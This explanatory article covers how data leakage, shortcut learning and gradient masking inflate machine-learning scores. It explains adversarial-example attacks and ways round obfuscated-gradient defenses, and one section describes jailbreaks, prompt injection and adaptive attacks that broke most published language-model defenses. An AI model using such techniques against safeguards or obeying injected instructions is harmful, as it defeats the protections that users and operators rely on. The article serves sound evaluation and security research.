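# Gradient masking, data leakage and shortcut learning: how evaluation artifacts produce false progress in machine learning

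## What are the three artifacts, and how does each raise a score?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An image classifier, for instance, takes in a photograph and outputs a label such as "cat". Training adjusts its many internal numbers, called parameters, until its labels match those on a large collection of photographs. Researchers can't simply read off the parameters how a model reaches its answers, so they judge it mainly by scoring it on a benchmark, a fixed task with fixed test items, and comparing the score with those of earlier models. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the field's "iron rule" is that the case for a new method largely depends on beating the best earlier score.

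An evaluation artifact is a flaw in testing that changes a system's score without a matching change in the ability or security researchers claim for it. Data leakage and shortcuts inflate scores for how often a model is right, while gradient masking inflates scores for how well it resists deliberate attempts to make it wrong. Understanding the artifacts requires knowing the different reasoning behind these two kinds of score.

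### Why accuracy on unseen data counts as evidence

The standard procedure is to collect labeled examples and divide them at random into a training set and a test set. The model learns only from the training set, and its accuracy is the share of test examples it labels correctly.

High accuracy on the training set does not show that a model can label new pictures. The *Generalization in Classification* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning explains that a model can reach 100% there by storing every picture with its label and looking the label up. This does not work on test items, because the model has not stored them. As in an opinion poll, the share of errors in the test sample also estimates the share of errors in the whole population of inputs, which nobody can measure directly. With *n* test items, the standard deviation of that estimate is at most √(0.25/*n*), so about 10,000 items are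 enough to estimate the true error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

A test score is reliable only under two conditions. The model's builder must have chosen the model without any contact with the test items, and those items must come from the population that the claim is about. A random split doesn't guarantee the second condition, because it only makes the test set resemble the training set. If the whole dataset is unusual in some way, both parts will be unusual in the same way. A larger test set fixes neither problem, because it reduces only the error due to chance.

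Researchers have been careless about the first condition for decades, with less harm than one might expect. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that statistical theory called for test sets to be locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet and evaluated on them repeatedly. Model rankings still held up surprisingly well from one image dataset to another, although accuracy figures did not, even between similar datasets. Claims that one model is better than another have therefore been more reliable than claims that a model is right 95% of the time, at least for the image benchmarks of the 2010s.

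### What an attack does, and what robust accuracy claims

Test accuracy measures how a model performs on naturally occurring inputs, but security depends on how it performs on inputs an attacker chooses. An adversarial example is an input altered within a stated limit so that the model gets it wrong. In images, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice.

Attackers usually find such alterations using a gradient. Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. A computer stores a color image of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, and raising any one of them a little moves the loss slightly up or down. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image lists how steeply the loss changes with each number. In training, the computer uses the gradient with respect to the parameters to adjust them and reduce the loss. An attacker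 leaves the parameters alone and uses the gradient with respect to the image to alter the image and increase the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a recipe with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the parameters, *L* the loss, and ε the perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the attacker may make. The attack changes every number in the image by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, it changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 left the digits readable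 to people, but a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong.

They attribute the attack's large effect to small changes adding up across many inputs. Suppose a model just multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the results. If there are *n* inputs and the weights have an average size of *m*, the attack shifts the sum by ε·*m*·*n*. With invented values of ε = 0.007, weights of size 0.01 and 150,528 inputs, changing one input shifts the sum by only 0.00007, but changing all of them shifts it by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift it by about 0.03. The damaging direction exists even if the attacker can't compute it, but an attacker is very unlikely to find it by chance.

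Later attacks take many steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed one of these, projected gradient descent, as the standard test. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a small step that increases the model's loss, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats. The attacker then restarts from other random points and keeps the result that is worst for the model.

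Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly when nobody has altered them. Robust accuracy is the share that no allowed alteration can turn into an error. Written out, an input *x* with label *y* counts as robust only if

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where *f* is the model and δ the alteration. The important words are "for every". There are far too many allowed alterations to try them all, so evaluators run an attack and count the inputs on which it fails. This makes for a lopsided kind of evidence. When an attack succeeds on an input, the matter is settled for that input. When it fails, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it, and as Mądry and colleagues concede, one can never be certain that a given attack has found the worst case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018),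 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry from the attacker's side: one working attack is enough to break a defense, while the defender has to show that none can work.

Robust accuracy is therefore always measured against a particular attack, and the result can overestimate the true value but not underestimate it. Mądry and colleagues tested their network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny photographs in ten categories. They reported 46% accuracy against a white-box attack, which has access to the model's internals, and more than 64% against weaker black-box attacks, which don't, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most 46%.

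### Three routes to a false score

**Data leakage** occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the model through the training data, the inputs or the test procedure. Similarly, if the answers to a licensing exam circulate beforehand, a candidate who understands a third of the material can score 95% without any error in the marking.

This is close to the older definition in *Leakage in data mining* (2012), which describes leakage as information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". All three routes occur in ordinary research. Duplicate records can put the same item in both the training set and the test set. An input can reveal the target. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs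 for it. And a researcher who looks at one model's test score before designing the next brings information from the test set into the design, even if no test item enters the training data.

Contamination is leakage in which test items or their answers were in the training data. It has become harder to exclude because language models train on huge crawls of the web, and evaluators often don't know or control what those crawls contain. Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, thinks this endangers even the previously stable rankings of models, since a worse model may rank higher just because its training prepared it more for the test.

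**A shortcut** is a decision rule that succeeds on the benchmark but not on the task the benchmark stands for. Suppose the author of a multiple-choice exam words the correct options so precisely that they are always the longest. A candidate who always ticks the longest option gets full marks without reading the questions or seeing leaked answers.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a minimal example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions. A test set from the same random split could not have revealed this,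 because a network could score highly on it by using shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The right rule depends on what people wanted from the model, which the training pictures did not determine.

The line between leakage and shortcuts is not sharp. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a "spurious relationship" between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data, and this definition would also cover many shortcuts. The terms still differ in that leakage concerns which information reached the model, while a shortcut is a rule the model learned.

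**Gradient masking** occurs when a model's gradients fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist. An evaluation that uses only attacks that follow these gradients gives the model too high a robustness score, because a different kind of attack can quickly find those examples.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. One of its examples is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an input by copying the label of the most similar stored example. This classifier has no gradient for an attacker to follow, but its mistakes remain. An attacker can still find them, for instance by training a second model to imitate the first and using the second model's gradients.

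Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 unaltered images correctly, and adversarial examples within the budget exist for 85 of those 90. Its robust accuracy is 5%. If masking makes the attack fail on 60 of the 85, the evaluator finds only 25 failures and reports 65%.

### An easy test and a weak search

Leakage and shortcuts unintentionally make the test easier for the model. It may have seen the answers in training, or it may rely on a cue, such as the correct option being the longest. Its answers are correct, but it would fail on other questions, so the score is an average over unsuitable items. Gradient masking unintentionally makes it harder for an attack to find inputs on which the model fails. Such inputs exist within the range that the robustness claim covers, but the search misses them and so underestimates the model's maximum loss.

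"Unintentionally" refers to the evaluation, whatever the people involved intended. Athalye and colleagues found that some defenses break the gradient by design and others by accident. In both cases, the reported number makes the model look better than it is.

Researchers in computer security have already put these problems next to each other. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, a paper for the 2022 USENIX Security Symposium, list ten pitfalls in the order in which a project meets them:

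- in collecting data: sampling bias and inaccurate labels;
- in building the model: data snooping, spurious correlations and biased parameter selection;
- in measuring performance: inappropriate baselines, inappropriate performance measures and the base rate fallacy (forgetting how rare attacks are when reading a detector's error rates);
- in deployment: lab-only evaluation and inappropriate threat models.

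Data snooping is another name for leakage, which means training with data that is typically not available in practice. Models learn shortcuts from spurious correlations. For example, Arp and colleagues describe an intrusion detector whose training attacks mostly came from one region of the network, so it may learn a range of addresses instead of anything about attacks. A threat model describes what an attacker knows and may do, and they consider it inappropriate if it ignores attacks on the model itself. Each of the 30 papers they reviewed had at least three of the ten pitfalls.

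The list by Arp and colleagues is only a partial precedent for comparing the three artifacts. They define the pitfall about threat models as a failure to consider attacks, and they don't mention gradient masking there. A team that runs a standard gradient attack against a masked model has considered attacks but still gets the wrong score. The team hasn't followed the advice that accompanies the definition, which is to assume an adaptive attacker who studies the particular defense and designs the attack to fit it.

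## How does gradient masking hide adversarial examples from an attack?

Papernot and colleagues illustrated gradient masking with a nearest-neighbor classifier, which replaces the whole model, but a much smaller change has the same effect. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) describes a hypothetical classifier that outputs probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. Changing a pixel slightly changes these probabilities, so an attacker can tell which changes make "cat" more likely. If the owner makes the classifier output only the word "airplane", the same small changes no longer affect the output, and the gradient is zero. The classifier still mislabels the same images as before, but the attacker has less information for finding them.

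Papernot had helped invent a defense that turned out to work this way. In defensive distillation, a second network learns from the probabilities that a first network outputs, which makes its responses smoother. Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method directly to a distilled network that classified handwritten digits, and the attack failed. They then trained an ordinary network to imitate the distilled one, attacked the imitation, and fed the resulting images to the distilled network. The images fooled it at every distillation setting tested. They hypothesized that distillation shrinks the gradients around the training points, while the imitation still has the gradients that the attack needs.

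*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the general rule that attackers can get around any defense that hampers the search for adversarial examples without correcting the wrong predictions. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Ian Goodfellow explains that a gradient can be useless to an attacker because it is too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender knows about it. Masking also inflates CLEVER, a score meant to give a lower bound on the change needed to fool a model, so measuring robustness without running attacks doesn't avoid the problem.

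### Where a projected-gradient attack stalls

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack from the previous section, repeats a single update:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after *t* rounds, α is the step size, and Proj moves any number more than ε from its original value back to the nearest allowed value. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 rounds.

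The update keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient (+1, −1 or 0) and discards its size, so a slope of 10⁻³⁰ moves the image as far as a slope of 10. A small gradient alone doesn't stop this attack. The attack stops moving the image when the computed gradient is exactly zero, and it makes no steady progress when the signs are wrong or change at random from one round to the next.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the stall. The input is a single number, the data point sits at 0.50, and the budget is 0.10, so the attacker may choose anything from 0.40 to 0.60. There are two classes, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct one. The model is wrong whenever that probability falls below one half, which means whenever the loss exceeds about 0.69. Here are the losses of two models:

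| Input | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the smooth model | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Loss of the masked model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |

The smooth model's loss rises steadily. The masked model's loss is flat up to 0.56, rises sharply between 0.56 and 0.58, and is flat again after that. Both models are wrong on every input above roughly 0.564, so neither is more secure.

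The attack starts at the data point, 0.50, with a step size of 0.02. On the smooth model the slope is positive, so the input moves to 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58, where the model makes an error. On the masked model the slope at 0.50 is zero, so each step adds 0.02 × 0 and the input stays at 0.50, even after a thousand steps. The evaluator therefore records a worst loss of 0.05, although the true worst loss is 3.05. This gap of 3.00 is the obscurity. If every test item behaved like this one, the attack would measure a robust accuracy of 0% for the smooth model and 100% for the masked model.

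The same table shows why imitation works. An attacker who finds 0.58 on the smooth model can try it on the masked model, where it also causes an error.

Random starting points also help in this example. One start in five lands above 0.56, where the attack succeeds, so ten starts find the error about 89% of the time. But images have thousands of dimensions. If finding an error required ten pixels to all start in the top fifth of their ranges, a random start would succeed about once in ten million tries.

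### Three ways to break a gradient, and how to repair them

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defense's design necessarily causes. They found three kinds, each of which requires a different change to the attack.

Gradients are *shattered* when they don't exist or are incorrect, usually because the defense contains an operation with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Every value between 0.60 and 0.70 gets the same code, so the slope inside that range is zero, as on the flat stretch in the table above.

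The repair is to run the model as it is in the forward direction, which gives its true output, but to substitute a similar function that has a derivative when computing the gradient backward. For thermometer encoding, they replaced each abrupt step with a ramp. Many other defenses clean up the image with some function *g* before passing it to the classifier *f*, and since cleaning changes the image only a little, *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*. The attacker can then pretend, on the backward pass only, that *g* does nothing:

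$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to find adversarial examples, though it needs more iterations. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well worked much worse, and against one defense it did not work at all.

*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that randomize something each time the model runs. One of them resized every image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position on a larger blank square. The gradient for one size and position is a poor guide to the next. The repair is to average. If *t* is a random transformation, then

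$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

so the attacker can draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each, and step in the average direction. Against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, ten samples per step gave useful gradients.

*Vanishing and exploding gradients* arise when a defense runs a long loop before classifying, with each pass feeding the next. Computing a gradient through the loop multiplies one factor per pass. With a factor of 0.5, the product is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ after 100 passes, and after 150 it rounds to zero as a standard 32-bit number. A factor of 2 produces about 10³⁰ after 100 passes.

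An attacker can avoid computing gradients through the loop by changing variables. The attacker writes the image as *x* = *h*(*z*), choosing *h* so that the loop *g* leaves its outputs unchanged, that is, *g*(*h*(*z*)) = *h*(*z*), and then searches over *z*. This had limited success in the experiments. Defense-GAN uses a generative network to replace each image with a similar one that the network can produce. The change of variables found adversarial examples that a perfect version of this defense would have left unchanged, but the actual, imperfect version altered them enough to make the attack fail. A second attack, which replaced the loop with a substitute on the backward pass, succeeded 45% of the time.

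### Nine defenses from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tried these repairs on papers accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They took the nine that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and of those seven the new attacks broke six completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. For four of the defenses, their account allows a direct comparison with the designers' own figures:

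| Defense | Accuracy against the designers' attack | Accuracy against the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image first | 46% | 9% |

The defense in the second row combines thermometer encoding with adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples. Adversarial training alone, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy in the same study, about 17 points more than the combination. In the published numbers, thermometer encoding had appeared to be an improvement of more than 30 points. The combination did worse because its designers had trained it against an attack that the encoding itself weakened.

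Averaging over samples made it practical to run an attack on random resizing that covered more of the possible sizes and positions. The defense's designers had considered such an attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

Two of the nine papers presented defenses that didn't mask gradients. One was the adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues. The other was a variant whose designers claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual budget, after running a strong attack themselves. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy of either defense enough to invalidate its claim, so the 16% figure held up, though it was low compared with 80%.

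The nine defenses came from papers at one conference in one year, so the seven-of-nine figure can't be used to estimate how common masking is among all defenses. The accuracies that remained also depend on the attacks used, and a stronger attack could lower them. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy, but Athalye and colleagues put the accuracy of its underlying principle at 0% and say their best attack failed because of imperfections in the implementation.

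### Masking that nobody designed

Gradients can also disappear through ordinary rounding. With two classes, the gradient of the standard loss, called cross-entropy, works out to

$$\nabla_x L = (1 - p)\,\nabla_x (z_2 - z_1)$$

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the model's raw scores for the correct and the wrong class, and *p* is the probability it computes from them for the correct class. An attacker cares about *z*₂ − *z*₁, because the label flips when it turns positive. But when the model is very confident, 1 − *p* is tiny, and if the computer rounds *p* to exactly 1, the whole gradient is zero.

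*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) documents gradient masking in undefended networks that sort scanned ballot bubbles into marked and unmarked. For one marked bubble, the raw scores were 49.218 and −48.582, which put the probability of "unmarked" at about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is too small for a 32-bit number to store at full precision, so the computer recorded it as zero, and the gradient was zero too. A similar-looking mark with scores of 18.516 and −18.059 gave a usable gradient. In one network trained on clear-cut bubbles, all 500 marked and 500 unmarked test bubbles had a zero gradient on the attack's first step.

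Dropping the factor (1 − *p*) fixes the attack, which then increases *z*₂ − *z*₁ directly. For a network trained on a harder mix of bubbles, the usual loss gave a robust accuracy of 16.8% at a budget of 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, although the larger budget gives the attacker more freedom. With the repaired loss, robust accuracy was 0% at both budgets.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, studied rounding error more generally and proposed rescaling the raw scores before every attack step to minimize the loss of precision. They compared the usual and rescaled losses on a few dozen published models, most of them trained for robustness. The rescaled loss reduced the accuracy under attack of one defense, "neural level sets", from 79.12% to 40.12%. This defense had looked almost immune under the usual loss,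 since its clean accuracy was 81.30%. Rounding rarely matters this much, and the difference for every other model was under four percentage points. The rescaled loss can still overestimate robustness. It left another model at 47.05% accuracy, while a much longer ensemble of attacks brought that model down to 39.76%.

This spread of results fits the view in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) that masking is a matter of degree, and that a defense may depend on it even if its designers tried hard to avoid it. Some masking comes from training for goals unrelated to adversarial examples. Differentially private training limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) links it to masked gradients and underestimated threats. Adversarial training can also cause gradient masking.

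### Weak searches over text

Since about 2023, much of the work on defenses has moved from image classifiers to language models. In a jailbreak, users word their requests so that the model produces material it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, but a low rate is evidence of security only if the attempts were strong.

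*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success rates. Evaluations of such defenses tended to use fixed lists of old attack prompts, or generic search programs that had little computing time and weren't adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues instead ran a loop that proposes texts, scores their effect on the defended model, and uses the scores to propose better ones. They built versions based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, they picked the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

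Most of the 12 defenses then failed more than 90% of the time. Two that rely on careful prompting had let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's stock attacks, but they let through over 95% of the new ones. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors Nasr and colleagues tested, failed 71% of the time. They warn against ranking the defenses by these figures, because they tested each one largely on the benchmarks its designers had used.

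This affects the score in the same way as gradient masking. The harmful inputs existed, but the search missed them, and the evaluators counted the misses as robustness. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, describes a close counterpart to the flat stretch in the one-dimensional example. It tried an attack that learns from a reward whenever an injection has some effect. For most combinations of model and defense, the reward stayed at exactly zero, so the attack had nothing to learn from. The paper did not count this in its favor, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

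The cause is different, though. A masked image classifier disables a search that works well on ordinary classifiers, and the search works again once the attacker repairs the gradient. Text has no such search to restore, because an attacker can't change a word by 0.007 as they could a pixel value, and a slight rewording can shift a model's behavior a lot or not at all. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend other methods. On a subset of their scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. An evaluator of a language model can't fix a weak search with a backward-pass substitute, and has to search longer, search differently or recruit more skilled attackers. Also, no ε limits what the attacker may write, so it is much less clear what a complete search would cover.

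Re-evaluations in 2026 have mostly pointed the same way:

- In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. These figures are for one small model, Qwen3-4B; on another, the gap was 11.5 points. MetaSecAlign and PIGuard were among the defenses that looked strongest against fixed attacks, and this group failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues had reached 96% and 71% on those two. The set-ups differ, but the figures clearly depend a great deal on who is searching.
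- *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made over 20,000 attempts against nine configurations. Wherever the model itself had to guard the secrets, the attacker got them in the end. The one defense that held was ordinary program code that checked the model's answers for secrets before the user saw them, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That is still a search that came up empty, but there is a better reason to believe it, since an attacker can't talk a fixed program into ignoring its rules.
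- For agents that browse the web, according to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive evaluation "remains limited in scope".

### Does masking at least stop weak attackers?

Few real attackers are researchers with a computing cluster, so a defense that stops only simple attacks might still be useful. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attempts.

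However, the argument does not justify the published scores. The designers of the ICLR defenses claimed white-box security, meaning security against an attacker who knows the model and the defense in full. Athalye and colleagues tested each defense under the conditions its designers had set, including the same perturbation budget, and found that the claims were false. They also reject claims of robustness that rest only on an attack being slow, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. For Nasr and colleagues, computational difficulty counts as security only when it is comparable to the difficulty of breaking encryption, and an attack that takes a day on a rented cluster is far easier than that.

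Masking probably doesn't stop weak attackers either. It stops attackers who have the model's internals and use them naively, but attackers without that access don't use the model's gradient. Papernot and colleagues used only the labels returned by digit classifiers hosted at Amazon and Google. After 800 queries to each, they had trained imitations of both, which they used to alter digits so that the hosted models mislabeled 96.19% and 88.94% of them, respectively. A model defended by thermometer encoding and adversarial training was 67% accurate on adversarial images made for another model, compared with 80% under its designers' own white-box attack.

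A claim about weak attackers can be sound if it states how weak they are. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest query budget tested. A company that can reliably cut off an attacker after 150 queries may quote the 87% figure if it also states the query limit.

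## How do leakage and shortcuts make a test easier than the task?

Leakage and shortcuts make test items easier for the model than the inputs it will receive in use, whereas gradient masking makes a search for failures unreliable.

### Eight types of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage into eight types. Four come from failing to keep training and test data apart, one from inputs that give away the answer, and three from testing on the wrong population.

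| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | A researcher scores the model on the data that trained it |
| | Joint preprocessing | A researcher copies rare cases to balance the data, and only then splits it |
| | Joint feature selection | A researcher uses all the data, test items included, to choose the most predictive inputs |
| | Duplicates | The same record sits in both the training set and the test set |
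| Illegitimate inputs | A stand-in for the answer | Blood-pressure drugs serve as an input for predicting high blood pressure |
| Test set from the wrong population | Temporal leakage | A model learns from later data and then "predicts" earlier events |
| | Dependent samples | Tissue images of the same patient sit in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | A test of autism diagnosis leaves out the borderline cases |

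Researchers can easily test a model on its own training data by accident if they preprocess the data before splitting it. For example, many datasets contain few examples of what researchers want to predict, so they copy the rare cases. Suppose a researcher ends up with ten copies of each rare case and then randomly assigns 80% of all records to the training set. For any copy in the test set, the chance that none of the other nine is in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model has therefore already been trained on practically every rare case in the test set. Researchers can avoid this problem by splitting the data first and copying only the training cases.

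Selecting features using the training and test data together raises the test score even though no test record enters the training set. For example, a researcher might have 10,000 measurements for each of 100 people, all of them random numbers unrelated to the outcome. By chance, each measurement will still correlate slightly with the outcome, with a standard deviation of about 1/√100 = 0.1, so more than 400 measurements will have a correlation stronger than 0.2 in either direction. If the researcher keeps only those and then sets 20 people aside for testing, the chosen measurements will tend to correlate with the outcome in those 20 people too, because their data helped determine which measurements were kept. If the researcher had selected measurements using only the other 80 people, the correlations among the 20 would average zero and the model would do no better than guessing.

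In the last group, whether a split is a mistake depends on what the researcher claims. The study with the tissue images was about predicting gene mutations in new patients, but its test set included patients who were also in the training data. The same split would be fine for a claim about new images of known patients. Arp and colleagues cite several malware detectors that looked better than they were because researchers had mixed old and new samples, whereas a detector in use has to recognize malware written after it was trained. Dependence between samples can also be hard to avoid, because researchers often don't know which samples are related. Proteins from the same family, for instance, are similar enough to cause a leak.

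### How many papers leakage affects

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found such errors in their own fields. In the 2022 version of their paper, they counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The version published in 2023 draws on two more reviews but has a lower count of 294 papers, also in 17 fields. Their running online list had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

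Stricter counting probably explains the drop from 329 to 294. The 2022 version included all 62 papers from a radiology review and all 30 from the security review by Arp and colleagues, while the online list includes 16 and 22, respectively. Many of the pitfalls in the security review, such as inaccurate labels, are not leakage.

These totals don't measure how common leakage is in science. Kapoor and Narayanan present theirs as a lower bound because each field has its own names for the errors, which prevented a systematic search, and because most reviews examined only the papers, not the code. Some reviews don't report how many papers without errors they examined. Among those that do, the share of papers with errors ranges from 15% in a neuroimaging review (18 of 122) to 100% in a review of satellite imaging (17 of 17). A paper's claim may still be true despite such an error, but it has less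 support than it seemed to.

### Civil-war forecasts

Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran analyses in civil war prediction, an area of political science, to find out how much leaks affect a field's conclusions. Several papers had reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method that adds up weighted inputs such as national income and poverty rates. A search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data.

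Four of the 12 papers contained leaks, and they were the only four that claimed complex models performed better. All had appeared in leading journals. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used inputs that were stand-ins for civil war itself, which led to near-perfect accuracy. None of these errors was visible in the text of the papers.

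The papers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with a war than to one without. A model that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their AUC advantage fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The older logistic regression models performed this well even though their designers meant them to explain past wars, not predict new ones.

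The leaks had helped logistic regression too, but the complex models benefited more. Leakage can therefore change which method scores highest as well as inflate every method's score. Even without leakage, a small test set may give an imprecise estimate. Another civil-war paper that Kapoor and Narayanan examined had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test set, so its reported AUC of 0.85 was compatible with anything from 0.66 to 0.95.

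A score that falls when someone fixes a leak is good evidence that the leak had inflated it. Researchers can also add a suspected leak and check whether the score rises. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility of visual quality assessment using deep features* describes a reimplementation of methods from five publications on judging the quality of images and videos. The publications had reported scores well above the best of their time, but the reimplemented methods did far worse. When the researchers added the suspected leaks to their code, they reproduced the published figures for four of the five.

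### Which leaks matter most

To compare types of leakage, researchers have to introduce each one on purpose while keeping everything else the same. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, using brain scans from four datasets that ranged from a few hundred people to nearly 8,000. They predicted people's age, reasoning test performance and attention problems from the strength of the connections between brain regions. They scored the predictions with *r*, the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

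These are the results for one of the datasets, with between 424 and 605 young people depending on the measure. The top row gives the score of the clean analysis, and the other rows give the change that each leak caused:

| | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean analysis | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Choosing connections on all the data | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Duplicating 20% of the people | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 |
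| Letting families straddle the split | +0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Removing the influence of background variables on all the data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 |

A fifth leak, correcting for differences between scanning sites on all the data, changed *r* by at most 0.01.

The clean analysis could not predict attention problems at all. With joint feature selection, the correlation rose to 0.48, which looks like a respectable finding. Predictions of age hardly improved, probably because many connections change with age and researchers would select mostly the same ones without the test data. The leak does the most harm when there is no real effect to find, so it is a greater risk in fields that study weak effects.

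Leakage also does more harm in small studies. The largest dataset was the least affected by joint feature selection, which is consistent with the random-number example. With 7,900 people instead of 100, the typical chance correlation shrinks from 0.1 to about 0.01.

The effect of families was small partly because most participants had no relatives in the study. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 563 pairs of twins, and the leak then raised *r* by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two measures. The effect varied widely in small samples. With 100 people from the largest dataset, letting members of the same family appear in both the training and test data changed the score for reasoning by between −0.34 and +0.25.

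Leakage does not always raise a model's score. Removing the influence of background variables from all the data at once lowered the scores or left them unchanged in every dataset, so a researcher who made this mistake might miss a real effect. A leak can also change what the model learns without changing its score. The weights of models with leaked families correlated between 0.79 and 0.94 with those of the clean models, so a neuroscientist asking which connections matter would get a somewhat different answer. The main results come from a simple linear model, and a more flexible one might gain more from leaked relatives or duplicates.

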